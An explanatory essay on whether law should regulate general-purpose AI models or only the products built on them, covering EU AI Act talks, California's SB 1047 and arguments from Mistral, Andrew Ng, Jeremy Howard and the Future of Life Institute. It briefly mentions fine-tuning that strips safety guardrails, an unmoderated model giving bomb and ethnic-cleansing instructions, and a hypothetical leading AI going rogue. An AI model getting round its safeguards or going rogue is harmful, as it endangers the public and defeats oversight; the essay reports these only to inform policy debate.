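# Should general-purpose AI models be regulated, or only the products built on them?

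## Models, systems and how access is sold

The law could regulate general-purpose AI models themselves, or only the products that companies build with them. The choice determines which companies must answer to a regulator, and at what point in a product's development.

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer or a description into a picture. The company that trains it, called its developer, sets up a structure of calculations (the architecture) and has computers adjust the numbers in that structure, often many billions of them, to improve the outputs. These numbers are called weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks and be built into many products. In the 2023 debate, the usual term was "foundation model". Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude,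 Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama.

An AI system is a model together with the parts that make it usable: an interface, instructions that the model receives with every conversation (the system prompt), tools such as a search engine or a price calculator, and filters that block certain requests or answers. A model alone gives users nowhere to type and has no access to a customer's file. ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT model inside it is one component, which OpenAI has replaced many times while keeping the product's name.

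Several parties can be involved between a model's training and its use. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes the developer, whom EU law calls the model's provider, from two kinds of downstream developer. Fine-tuners train an existing model further on their own material, and integrators build it into a finished application. A deployer is an organisation that uses the application in its own work, such as a hospital or a bank. The user is the person who operates the application, but the person with the most at stake may be someone else, such as a job applicant whom the software ranks. One large company can fill all of these roles at once.

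### How a model reaches others

The most familiar way to sell access is a chatbot subscription, where the customer buys a finished system. Anthropic sells its Claude Fable 5.2 model this way to individuals, teams and large companies. It sells the same model to software developers, directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the company's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Software developers usually buy access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send text to the model on its developer's servers and receive its output. The weights never leave those servers. Küspert, Moës and Dunlop (2023), in *The value chain of general-purpose AI*, pointed out that the model's developer can therefore set conditions of access, log what customers do and respond to misuse, while customers may have only a limited ability to examine or retrain the model.

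API customers pay by the token, a fragment of text that Anthropic's *Pricing* page puts at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. In late November 2026 the price list in OpenAI's *Flagship models* had GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output. The bill follows from a simple formula:

cost = (input tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × input price) + (output tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × output price)

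Suppose a small company runs a customer-service bot that handles 20,000 conversations a month, with five replies in each. The bot sends its instructions and the conversation so far with every request, so input grows faster than output. If each conversation uses 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens (about 600 words), the monthly total is 120 million input tokens, which cost $240, and 16 million output tokens, which cost $160. The company pays $400, or two cents a conversation, and less if it uses the discount for repeated text. The same usage would cost $1,600 with OpenAI's more expensive GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. It would cost $20 with Claude Haiku 5.5, at the $0.10 and $0.50 listed for shorter prompts in Anthropic's *Pricing* table. A company with a bill of this size can offer the public a current model without employing anyone able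 to test it for dangerous abilities.

Subscriptions and metered access can overlap. Under some enterprise agreements, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card* applies per-token charges to the chatbot as well.

Resale through a cloud company adds another party. Amazon and Google bill customers for Claude on the platforms they run themselves. On other platforms, Anthropic meters the use and the charge appears on the customer's Amazon or Microsoft bill. Küspert and colleagues also described consulting firms that resell or relicense a model, so a downstream developer may not deal directly with the company that trained it.

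A developer can instead release an open-weight model, publishing the weights for anyone to download. As Küspert and colleagues observed, this requires only a one-off contact between developer and downloader, after which the developer loses control over what others do with the model. Downloaders must have their own computing power or rent it. Developers who give weights away can still earn money indirectly by selling hosting, technical support or a better, closed version.

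A developer can run a model inside its own company, to write software or carry out research, before or instead of selling it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose AI models counts APIs, downloads, cloud services and integration into applications as ways of placing a model on the market. It also counts internal use, but only if the process is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Purely internal research seems to meet neither condition.

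### One model in three products

Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday coding and office work, could power a customer-service bot, a hiring tool and a coding agent at the same time. Anthropic makes one set of initial decisions for all three, before it knows who the customers will be. It decides what data to train the model on, how much computing power to use, which abilities to test for, which requests the model should refuse, and through which channels to sell it.

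Anthropic's *Customer support agent* guide describes the work left for the bot's downstream developer, using a fictional car insurer as the example. The developer writes the bot's identity, the facts about the insurer's policies, sample conversations, and rules, including one against making promises the bot has no authority to make. It connects a tool that calculates a quote from the car's make, model, year and mileage and the driver's age, and then builds the chat window. It also sets its own quality targets, for which the guide suggests 95% accuracy in passing difficult cases to a human and 100% in handling quotes. None of this work changes the model's weights. The insurer, as deployer, decides how many staff support the bot and what they are allowed to correct.

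The software firm that builds the hiring tool decides whether the model reads only the CV or also a recorded interview, whether it produces a summary or a ranking, and whether to check the rankings for bias against women or older applicants. The employer that buys the tool decides whether a recruiter looks at the people it ranked last. Anthropic can permit or forbid such use in its terms, but it does not see the vacancy and cannot know which qualifications the job needs.

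A coding agent gives the model tools to read files and run commands, and lets it work through many steps without a person approving each one. The European Commission's service desk for the AI Act considers such an agent typically an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface. The model's developer is often also the integrator. Anthropic, for example, sells its own agent, Claude Code, which costs companies about $13 per programmer per working day on average. The integrator chooses which commands need a person's permission, and the deployer chooses which files and passwords the agent can reach. The agent's ability to write programs or find flaws in them still depends heavily on how the developer trained the model.

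### Where the model ends

Claude Fable 5.2 comes with filters for cybersecurity and biology. When they flag a question, Anthropic's own applications pass it to a weaker model, while API customers must configure this fallback themselves. A customer can therefore select Fable and receive an answer from another model, which raises the question of whether the product is the weights alone or the weights and the filters together.

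Existing definitions do not settle the difference between a model and a system. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms but only 43 of an AI model. Many derive from the wording of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which the EU and others borrowed. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the system's surroundings; by 2024 it also used the word for the core component that produces outputs. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model without first defining a model.

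Sun and colleagues propose that an element belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained numbers, called weights. They also include the architecture, because the weights are useless without it. System prompts, databases that the system searches, settings that control randomness and filters that follow fixed rules all fall outside the model. A trained filter is harder to classify because it has its own weights, and Sun and colleagues list it only as something that may count. A small set of extra weights that a fine-tuner attaches to an existing model counts as part of that model.

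That definition is narrow, and developers increasingly describe something wider. Sun and colleagues trace this change in the safety documents released with new models. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has used "system card" since GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind still published a "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, but it covers product-level safety filtering. A rule that covered only the weights would miss safeguards that developers rely on. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already lists filters and staged API access among suitable measures.

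In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in the model, but the court focused on how they had changed the system prompt, configured the safety limits and designed the app. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted the ChatGPT system, partly over personal data that OpenAI had used to train its underlying model. OpenAI owned both the system and the model, so it could change either in response to the order. If a separate firm had run the chatbot, the order would have applied to a company with no control over the training.

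Modified models are also hard to classify. The European Commission treats a company that alters a model as the provider of a new one only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. Sun and colleagues object that a little fine-tuning can change behaviour sharply, and even bypass safety guardrails, while a large update may change less. They argue that the boundary is useful only insofar as it reflects who controls what, and that legislators should redraw it when it no longer does. This seems right, and it makes the dispute over definitions less important. A law can cover a developer's filters by naming them, without defining them as part of the model.

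### What a rule can demand

Model-level regulation attaches duties to a model or its supply, however the model is later used. Application-level regulation attaches them to a particular system or use, such as hiring or diagnosis. The table lists typical duties of each kind. Those on the left follow the European Commission's list, except for approval before release, which goes beyond the notification that EU law requires for the most capable models. Those on the right draw on Teichmann's account of the EU's rules for high-risk systems. A 2026 amendment delayed the starting dates of those rules, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

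| Matter | Duty on the model | Duty on the application |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Records of training and testing; information for downstream developers | Technical file and instructions for one intended use |
| Testing | Evaluation of general abilities, including deliberate attempts to provoke harmful outputs | Risk management and accuracy checks for the intended use |
| Security | Protection of the weights and servers against theft | Protection of the application and the data it handles |
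| After release | Reports of serious incidents to an authority | Logs, monitoring, and suspension if the system poses a risk |
| Before release | Approval by an authority | Assessment that the system conforms to the rules |
| People | None specific to a use | Human oversight, staff training, notice to those affected |

A developer can carry out everything in the middle column without knowing who will use the model, but assessing a hiring tool requires knowing that it is for hiring. The integrator also relies on the developer's documentation to assess risks and write its own, as Teichmann describes. If the law doesn't require the developer to supply that information, the firm behind the hiring tool gets only what its contract provides.

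Opponents of EU rules for foundation models argued in November 2023 for regulating only applications. Supporters of this approach think the law should judge the system people use, in the setting where it can do harm. Supporters of regulating models reply that developers already sell access to models as a product, and that this product can supply harmful capabilities regardless of what downstream developers build. Others would regulate the developer, basing its duties on features of the company, such as its spending, and covering all its conduct, including its work on models it never sells.

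## The case for regulating applications and not models

### How the dispute arose

The EU's AI Act began as a law about AI systems. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, the original framework based duties on the context in which a system was used, favoured no particular technology, and held the provider of the finished system mainly responsible. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still drafting the law, and they began to write separate rules for the models behind such products.

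The talks broke down on 9 November 2023. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), speakers at a meeting of a technical committee of the member states opposed any rules for foundation models. Representatives of the European Parliament reportedly left two hours early because there was nothing more to discuss. Germany, France and Italy had changed their position under pressure from national AI companies, including Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral.

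Italy, France and Germany circulated their alternative, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, on 18 November 2023. It starts from the principle that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". The governments accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems, but for the models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing the model's abilities and limits, its intended use, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could check the cards and receive complaints. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could add them after an observation period, but only if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches, and only after an impact assessment. The governments also rejected a two-tier scheme for foundation models.

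Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, argued on economic grounds that Europe had to regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide" (Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023).

A compulsory model card regulates the model itself, so the governments did not fully follow their own principle. The dispute was over how much the law should demand of model developers and whether it should punish them. The compromise of December 2023 gave each side something. According to a commentator in Verfassungsblog (2023), it placed weak transparency and copyright duties on all general-purpose models and, by default, stricter rules on models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

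### Mensch's argument

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, made the best-known argument against rules for models in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced on 16 November. Mensch called the model the engine behind some applications and wrote that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He compared it to the programming language C, which is legal even though the law bans malware written in it. He argued that a language model is also a way of programming a computer, at a higher level of abstraction than C, and that nothing in its behaviour justifies different legal treatment.

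Mistral had already acted on this view when it released its first model, Mistral 7B, without any moderation. The model would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which ChatGPT and Meta's Llama refused to do. "It was not a mistake," Mensch told an audience in October, as reported in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He thought it best to build a model that can answer anything and then instruct it on what to refuse. He held the application maker responsible for safe distribution, but thought companies like Mistral should supply the tools for restraining the model. He called the technology neutral, "just a mathematical tool", in an interview republished in *Open Models (w/ Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (w/ Stefano Ermon)* (Midha, Mensch and Ermon, 2024).

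The comparison with a programming language has a weakness. Someone who writes malware in C must already know how malware works, but Mistral 7B's instructions supplied some of the knowledge needed to make a bomb.

Mensch also expected rules on applications to influence model developers indirectly. TubeGraph summarises his explanation on *Unsupervised Learning*, a podcast by the investor Redpoint Ventures. When regulators require application makers to show that their products work correctly and safely, those makers look for models they can easily control and verify for their particular task. Model developers then have to meet that demand to keep their customers. Mensch called this "second order pressure" and wanted application makers to have better testing tools.

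The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, predicted the opposite. Its *Protect the EU AI Act* argued that burdening application developers gives model developers no incentive to build in safety controls, and noted that the European Digital SME Alliance had raised the same point on behalf of 45,000 enterprises. Which prediction holds probably depends on the customer. A large bank can ask for test results and switch suppliers, while a small firm with a $400 monthly bill accepts the published terms. Customers also press only for what affects their own product. The maker of a hiring tool has reason to demand fair rankings, but little reason to ask whether the same model could help someone design a weapon.

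Mistral had a direct interest in the outcome. Mensch told the investor Elad Gil that he had spoken up because of a "big movement against open source AI" (transcript published by Gil, *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*). The company was also negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules (MLex, *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*). Mensch's opposition later softened somewhat. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*, reported that he thought the Act was perhaps premature and too focused on technology, but not Europe's biggest problem. Four months later Mistral signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause (MLex, 2025, *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*).

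### The wider case in four premises

In the United States the same dispute centred on SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of very large models assess them for the capacity to cause critical harm before release. The legislature passed it in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, as Carnegie Endowment (2024) recounts. Its opponents included the computer scientist Andrew Ng and Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI laboratory Answer.AI. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has published a similar case against regulating models. Their arguments rest on four premises:

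1. The risk of a model depends on how people use it.
2. The maker of a general tool cannot foresee or control its uses.
3. Other law deals with the finished product or the harmful act, and leaves the underlying technology alone.
4. Rules for models fall hardest on small companies and on developers who publish their models openly.

The *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, uses electric motors to argue that danger depends on use. A 100-horsepower motor, suitable for a car, can do more damage than a 2-horsepower blender motor, but either could go into a dangerous medical device, an armed drone or a laboratory making a bioweapon. Governments therefore regulate devices and weapons, and Ng thought judging an AI model by its size was as mistaken as judging a motor by its power. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), he added that nobody can tell whether a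 blender is safe by examining its motor. He credited the idea that safety is a property of applications to the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The newsletter accountableai, in *SB 1047*, called their argument one of the most compelling objections to the bill, but still supported the bill as a reasonable precaution under great uncertainty.

Howard argued in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024) that the creator of a model can no more guarantee harmless use than the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor can. If the law makes such people liable, he argued, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will build general tools. Ng pointed out that users can strip the safety training from an open model by fine-tuning it, and can trick closed models into giving harmful answers. His most persuasive example, in *Regulate AI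 Applications, Not Technology* (2024), is the fake product review. A genuine customer who wants help with a review and a spammer who wants to invent one may send the same request, so the developer has no obvious way to train the model to refuse only the spammer.

This shows that developers cannot prevent every misuse, but they may still be able to prevent some, especially when they sell access through an API and can close an abuser's account. A law could also require reasonable precautions without making developers guarantee that no misuse occurs.

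Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz observed in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that American law placed no burdens on TCP/IP, the protocol that connects computer networks, or on the protocols behind websites and email. It held people accountable for what they did with those protocols. Similarly, the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer without regulating how hammers are made. These examples support the claim that the law traditionally leaves some tools alone, but they don't show whether it also leaves engines and other hazardous inputs alone.

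Opponents of regulating models argue that the costs of compliance could harm competition as well as safety. Howard expected that fees, audits and legal advice would keep small firms out, and that fear of penalties would discourage researchers. Perault argued that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, while start-ups cannot. Ng suspected some large companies of exaggerating the dangers of AI to obtain rules that would hurt their open-source competitors. He also wrote in TIME in 2024 that academics need open models to study the technology and find its faults, so a law that discourages developers from releasing them could make AI less safe.

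None of the three gives a figure for the cost of compliance, which depends heavily on how the rules are drafted. By the time Ng wrote in TIME, amendments to SB 1047 had exempted developers from some requirements below thresholds of $10 million or $100 million. CEPS (2026), another Brussels think tank, explains that the EU exempts open models from some of its rules until they cross a threshold of high-impact capability. Ng favoured stricter rules for applications that reach more people, so a company with 100 million users would have heavier duties than a project testing on 100.

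Andreessen Horowitz has money at stake in this argument. In December 2023, it led a €385 million investment in Mistral that valued the company at €2 billion, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents a16z on €385 Million Series A Funding Round* (2023). Anjney Midha, a venture partner at the firm, sits on Mistral's board, as Midha, Bornstein and Radovanovic disclose. Perault's article carries a notice that its views are the author's and not the firm's. Ng also manages an investment fund, AI Fund.

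Howard later summarised his advice as "legislate systems, not models". After publishing *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), he learned from a California legislative committee that the definition of AI in SB 1047 was originally meant to cover systems. He attributed the problems he had found in the bill to this mistake in the definition.

### Why a model makes a poor target

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in June 2025) gives a more careful version of the case. It begins with software built for one task, such as scoring loan applicants or screening tenants. These products all help someone make a decision about a person, so they raise similar concerns about discrimination, privacy and the right to an explanation. A single law can address those concerns across many industries, as Colorado's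 2024 AI law tried to do.

A general-purpose model can score loan applicants, write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code. The story may contain unsuitable content, the legal document an invented fact, and the code a security flaw. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single objective unites these uses, and they describe rules for the model as a whole as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Such rules have to leave out the details that made each use a concern. The uses share mostly technical features, such as the model's size or its training compute, which are a poor guide to any particular harm.

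General-purpose models are hard to test for the same reason. An evaluator can run a loan-scoring tool on past applicants and compare its predictions with who repaid, because the task, the range of inputs and the right answers are known. For a general-purpose model, evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, which are often poor predictors of performance in a specific job. Fine-tuning or a different prompt can then change the results. Wang and colleagues therefore criticise SB 1047 for requiring developers to assess harm before anyone knew the users, the setting or the organisation involved. An article in Fortune (2026) similarly objects to certification before release, on the grounds that nobody can predict what a system will do with a tool that does not exist yet. It recommends continuous evaluation in real use.

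Technical definitions also invite evasion. Wang and colleagues cite EU rules on crops altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which fell outside the definition. These methods cause random mutations and can produce similar commercial traits, but the resulting crops may carry comparable or greater risks.

The argument works well against certifying a model as safe for every purpose. It is weaker against duties that apply whatever the model is used for, such as protecting the weights from theft or giving customers accurate documentation. Some technical measures are also better indicators of potential harm than others. A test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws is much more closely related to a specific danger than training compute is.

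Wang and colleagues would allow technology-specific regulation where rules on uses are demonstrably impractical, where the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and where the benefits outweigh the harms. They compare catastrophic risks from AI to nuclear safety, where waiting for an accident before acting would be unacceptable. They also reject a general exemption for model developers, who are few, hold great market power and keep control over the systems they release. Mensch goes much further in opposing model regulation, claiming that there is nothing to regulate in a neutral tool.

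### Too many uses to police

The main objection to regulating applications is that regulators could never keep up with the uses. Jeremie Harris made this argument in testimony to the industry committee of Canada's House of Commons, recorded by openparliament.ca. He said that no one can count the applications of a tool like ChatGPT, which people will use in health care today, in space exploration tomorrow and in software engineering the day after. He called regulating such a model use by use a "losing game of whac-a-mole". Harris limited this objection to the more extreme risks. He supported regulating applications for other matters and saw the two approaches as complementary.

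Supporters of application rules answer that the law can prohibit a harm without listing the tools or settings that might produce it. Ng's example is the DEFIANCE Act, a bill the US Senate passed in 2024 to penalise people who make or distribute sexual deepfakes without consent. It would apply whether the offender used an image generator or drew the picture in Microsoft Paint. The Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake reviews works the same way. Perault adds that existing laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair trade contain no exception for AI, so governments should fund their enforcement and train prosecutors to build such cases. Tech Policy Press cites HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which already governs how AI tools handle patient data although it predates their widespread use.

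This largely answers the objection about numbers, since a fraud law doesn't have to list the methods of fraud. But such laws mostly act after the harm, and they work only if the authorities can find the offender and the penalty can deter or compensate. They offer little protection against a disaster that no penalty could repair. Harris also had in mind models with a strong awareness of their own situation, which he thought were themselves the source of the danger. In that case there may be no human offender to punish. Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubts that rules on either uses or models would deal reliably with the most distinctive risks of advanced AI.

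Ng argued that the extreme cases are very unlikely. In his Senate statement he estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 100 years at one in ten million, by multiplying three guesses: 0.1% that a leading system goes rogue, 1% that other systems fail to stop it, and 1% that it gains the means to kill everyone. He presented the calculation as an illustration with debatable assumptions, and the result is very sensitive to them. Each figure has to be the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. If leading models share training methods, the fault that turned one rogue might also affect the others, and 1% would then be far too low for the second step. Raising the last two figures to 10% makes the result one in 100,000, a hundred times higher.

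Ng argued that the laboratory work needed to make a bioweapon would remain very difficult even with AI's advice. According to Wang and colleagues, an attacker needs materials, equipment and skill to turn a design into a living organism, so governments can screen the supply of biological materials, license researchers and secure laboratories without regulating a model. Wang and colleagues also warn that AI could weaken these barriers, for instance by finding a route that uses uncontrolled materials. For cyberattacks, which need no laboratory, Ng relied on defenders using AI to find and repair flaws first. He acknowledged that a regional bank might fail to do so before a hostile state attacked, and proposed investing in AI-enabled defences and having government help spread good security practice.

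## The case for regulating models because access to them is sold

### The Future of Life Institute's reply

The Future of Life Institute published its reply to France, Germany and Italy in November 2023, while the talks on the AI Act were still in trouble. Opponents of rules for foundation models had argued that the law regulates no other product at the level of the model, only at the level of the system a person uses. The institute countered that OpenAI and its competitors already sell access to their models and treat them as products in their own right. If so, a rule for GPT models is already a rule for a product, though software firms buy that product more often than the public does.

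It then argued that this product merited regulation because few others can give people instructions for making malware, building weapons or spreading pathogens.

The institute accepted that downstream developers and deployers must handle the risks of their own uses. But it argued that a model developer's choices of data and design affect the safety of every product built on the model. An application maker can reduce factual mistakes, but a more accurate model would make all the applications built on it more reliable. The institute therefore wanted developers to govern their training data, and it wanted compulsory testing, by the developer and by outsiders, to decide whether a model was fit for supply in the EU. *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future*, from the Centre for Future Generations, made the same point by analogy with a building, where inspecting the rooms does not help much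 if the overall design is faulty.

The institute overstated this when it wrote that biased training data will increase discriminatory outputs "irrespective of what product developers do". A firm that makes a hiring tool can remove names and photographs from CVs before the model reads them, and check the rankings afterwards. But the firm cannot change what the model has learned, and a CV without a name may still reveal a person's sex or origin.

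Mensch raised a more basic objection in an interview for TechCrunch's *France's Mistral dials up call for EU AI Act to fix rules*. He said that knowing a model's training data does not show whether it will behave well in health care, for example. The only way to find out is to run it on the task. That is a good reason to test applications, but finding a fault is easier than repairing it. *Not regulating AI should be out of the question* (Shrishak, 2023) describes a healthcare provider whose chatbot gives patients false information. The provider might have a duty to fix the chatbot but lack the datasets and information needed to do so. It could add a filter, change supplier or switch the chatbot off, but the fault would remain in the model for everyone else who uses it.

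The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned in its briefing *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) that errors in a foundation model can spread quickly to the applications built on it. It called foundation models a "single failure point", whose flaws would be impossible to trace and mitigate if the whole burden fell on downstream firms. It cited Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, who said that products built around one version of an OpenAI model could suddenly break when OpenAI altered it.

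It also costs less for the developer to test a model once than for every firm building on it to repeat the test. Suppose 1,000 firms build on the same model, and a test for a particular flaw costs €20,000. If every firm runs the test, they spend €20 million in total, when the developer could have run it once for €20,000. The saving applies only to flaws that show up whatever the model is used for, so each firm still has to test for flaws specific to its own product.

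When a model runs on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI can correct a flaw once and every API customer receives the correction. This is a better reason to give OpenAI the duty than the claim that tracing the flaw is "impossible", which is too strong, at least for such models.

Finally, the institute argued that codes of conduct would not bind anyone, because companies could pick the rules they liked or leave, as X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's code on disinformation. Model cards were already widely used and relied on the developer's own assessment. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* called the governments' "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron.

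The example of X only partly fits the governments' plan, because developers could not simply have walked away from compulsory model cards. But the plan had no penalties at first, so it was weak when companies were most likely to ignore it. Mensch told TechCrunch that he opposed codes of conduct and wanted binding law for finished products. The argument against voluntary codes therefore counts against the three governments' plan but not against his position.

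### Hammers and guns

The institute also argued that restrictions on developing and distributing a technology can make it less destructive even in the wrong hands, though it agreed that people contribute to any harm. It was responding to a popular comparison between general-purpose AI and a hammer, whose maker seems to bear no responsibility because nothing in the hammer's design can stop its owner from hitting someone. The institute likened this reasoning to the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people."

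This refutes the idea that the law should leave a tool alone whenever a person chooses to misuse it. A gun law can limit how fast a weapon fires or who may buy one, even though a person pulls the trigger. But this does not show that AI models have more in common with guns than with hammers, and the institute gave no evidence of how far gun restrictions reduce deaths. Its principle would also justify requiring hammers to be made of rubber, which would prevent some injuries but make it hard to drive nails. A restriction has to prevent enough harm to justify the useful work it obstructs.

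Unlike a hammer or gun manufacturer, a model's developer can train its product to refuse some requests and, when selling access through an API, can cut off a customer who keeps asking for malware. The hammer comparison works better for open-weight models, whose developers cannot cut off users this way.

The gun comparison is also imperfect, because gunmakers design weapons to injure or to threaten injury, whereas a model's dangerous abilities are often useful ones. A model that can find a flaw in a program for an attacker can also find it for a programmer who wants to fix it, so limiting that ability would hinder both.

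### Separating the two premises

The institute's opening argument contains two premises: developers sell access to models, and models can supply harmful capabilities. They do different work.

Selling something does not by itself justify special rules for it. Publishers sell chemistry textbooks that explain reactions a bomb-maker could use. Search engines earn money from advertisements beside their results, and cloud companies rent out computers that customers could use to run malware. All these businesses must keep their contracts and avoid deceiving customers, but nobody thinks a textbook needs a safety test merely because it is sold. The EU does have special rules for very large search engines, but they apply because of how many users those search engines have.

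The first premise is still a reasonable reply to the objection that a model is only a component and so cannot be a proper object of product regulation, since customers buy access to that component every day. But answering this objection does not give a reason to regulate models.

The second premise does give a reason to regulate models, whether or not anyone pays for them. Mistral let people download its first model for free. According to Shrishak, it became clear within days that anyone could use it to produce detailed instructions for ethnic cleansing. Charging for the model would not have made those instructions any more dangerous. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted the same rules for foundation models "regardless of distribution channel", with no exemption for open-source ones. A free model may even be more worrying, because its developer cannot take it back once people have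 downloaded it.

But the second premise needs more support than the institute gave it. The institute wrote that "few" other products have such abilities, which concedes that some do, and textbooks and search engines are obvious candidates. The case therefore depends on evidence of the model's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Tech Policy Press' *A false confidence in the EU AI Act* also argues that treating risk as a property of the model can distract regulators from the institutions and social conditions that determine whether harm occurs. For example, a model that can design a pathogen is more dangerous where anyone can order the materials.

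The premises that a model is sold and that it is dangerous are also not always true of the same models. A company may charge for a translation model that could not help anyone build a weapon, while another gives away a model that writes effective malware. A law covering only models that are both sold and dangerous would miss the malware model, and a law covering models that are either would put the translation model under rules meant for weapons. Whether a model is sold therefore cannot decide whether it needs strict safety rules.

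The institute's other points do not depend on models being sold either. Biased data and hidden faults spread because many firms reuse the same model, and they would spread just as far if the model were free.

### What a sale does add

Selling access to a model brings in money, and it seems fair that those who profit from a risk should help pay to reduce it. Teichmann calls this the principle of benefit and compares it to making polluters pay. It is one of four principles he uses to divide duties, along with control, foreseeability and the capability to act. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested funding the regulator through a compulsory fee on developers above some threshold of computing power or spending. It noted that the European Medicines Agency gets 80% of its funding from the companies it regulates.

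Supporters of model rules also tried to estimate what compliance would cost. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, assessed 16 items that a developer might have to disclose and judged the cost of 13 to be minimal. The other three, which covered data sources, a summary of the data, and risks with their remedies, would carry "some cost". The centre left out lawyers' fees and could not confidently estimate the cost of the stricter duties it proposed for the most influential models. In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute said that testing, monitoring and transparency would cost only a small fraction of what it costs to buy the computing power needed to train any model above the EU's threshold, but it did not give a figure.

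Developers who sell access can usually afford such costs, but so can some who don't. Meta gave Llama away while it earned its money from advertising. Whether a company can pay depends on its total resources, and sales of the model are only one source of them.

A sale also comes with a contract, which can forbid certain uses and give the developer grounds to end access. But contracts can also help developers avoid responsibility, and Stanford CRFM observed that developers often have much more bargaining power than their customers. AlgorithmWatch's *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023) objected that a compromise text from Spain, which then chaired the talks between member states, would let developers disclaim responsibility in their terms of use if they made reasonable efforts to detect abuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute had found a similar loophole in the member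 states' earlier draft. Small firms can rarely negotiate such terms away, which is a reason for the law to set some of the contract's terms.

Many sales also create a continuing relationship. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted developers who offer an API to run a complaints channel for serious risks, and to correct the problem where possible or otherwise notify the authorities. Such a duty makes sense only while the developer is still running the model. Whether users pay matters little, because the developer of a free chatbot has the same continuing connection to it, while a company that sold a copy of its weights outright would have almost none.

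Charging for access makes it easier to count a model's users. Stanford CRFM wanted the strictest rules to depend on a model's demonstrated effect on society, and proposed the number of paying customers as one measure, since every developer knows it. Open models have no customer list, so for these the centre suggested that downstream developers declare which models they rely on, much as scientists cite the papers they use.

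Finally, regulators do not need a sale to have a legal basis for acting under the EU's AI Act. European product law imposes duties on a company when it places something on the market, which gives regulators a definite moment to check it. The Act counts a model as supplied "whether for a fee or free", as Teichmann puts it, so the duties depend on supply, and a sale is only the most common commercial form of supply.

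The Act as first proposed did not neatly cover models, even when they were supplied to others. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that product-safety law is designed for products with a specific use or market, which foundation models lack. *A law for foundation models*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, described them as "undefined and mouldable digital plasticine" that fell outside the original proposal. A later journal article, *Technology neutrality as a way to future-proof regulation*, found that the separate provisions for models significantly improved the Act's scope and its ability to cope with change.

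### Allies with other reasons

Plenty of organisations wanted rules for foundation models in 2023, but hardly any of them relied on the fact that developers sell access.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance cared mainly about who would pay for compliance. Its paper *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* predicted that large developers would pass the responsibility to the small firms that build on their models. The Alliance wanted an independent body to check the large models. The Future of Life Institute and the Centre for Future Generations both cited the Alliance in support of their case, but it agreed with them only in part. Its president, Oliver Grün, thought the law should essentially regulate applications, and models only "if they dominate the market". The Alliance proposed to identify dominant models by computing power, end users and business customers,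 and it welcomed deregulation for start-ups and medium-sized developers.

This is an argument about market power. A rule based on it would cover a harmless model that everyone uses, and could leave out a dangerous one from a small company. When the EU reached its compromise in December, the Alliance wrote in *The EU agrees on rules to support the uptake of trustworthy AI* that it was pleased with a threshold it thought would catch only three companies, all American.

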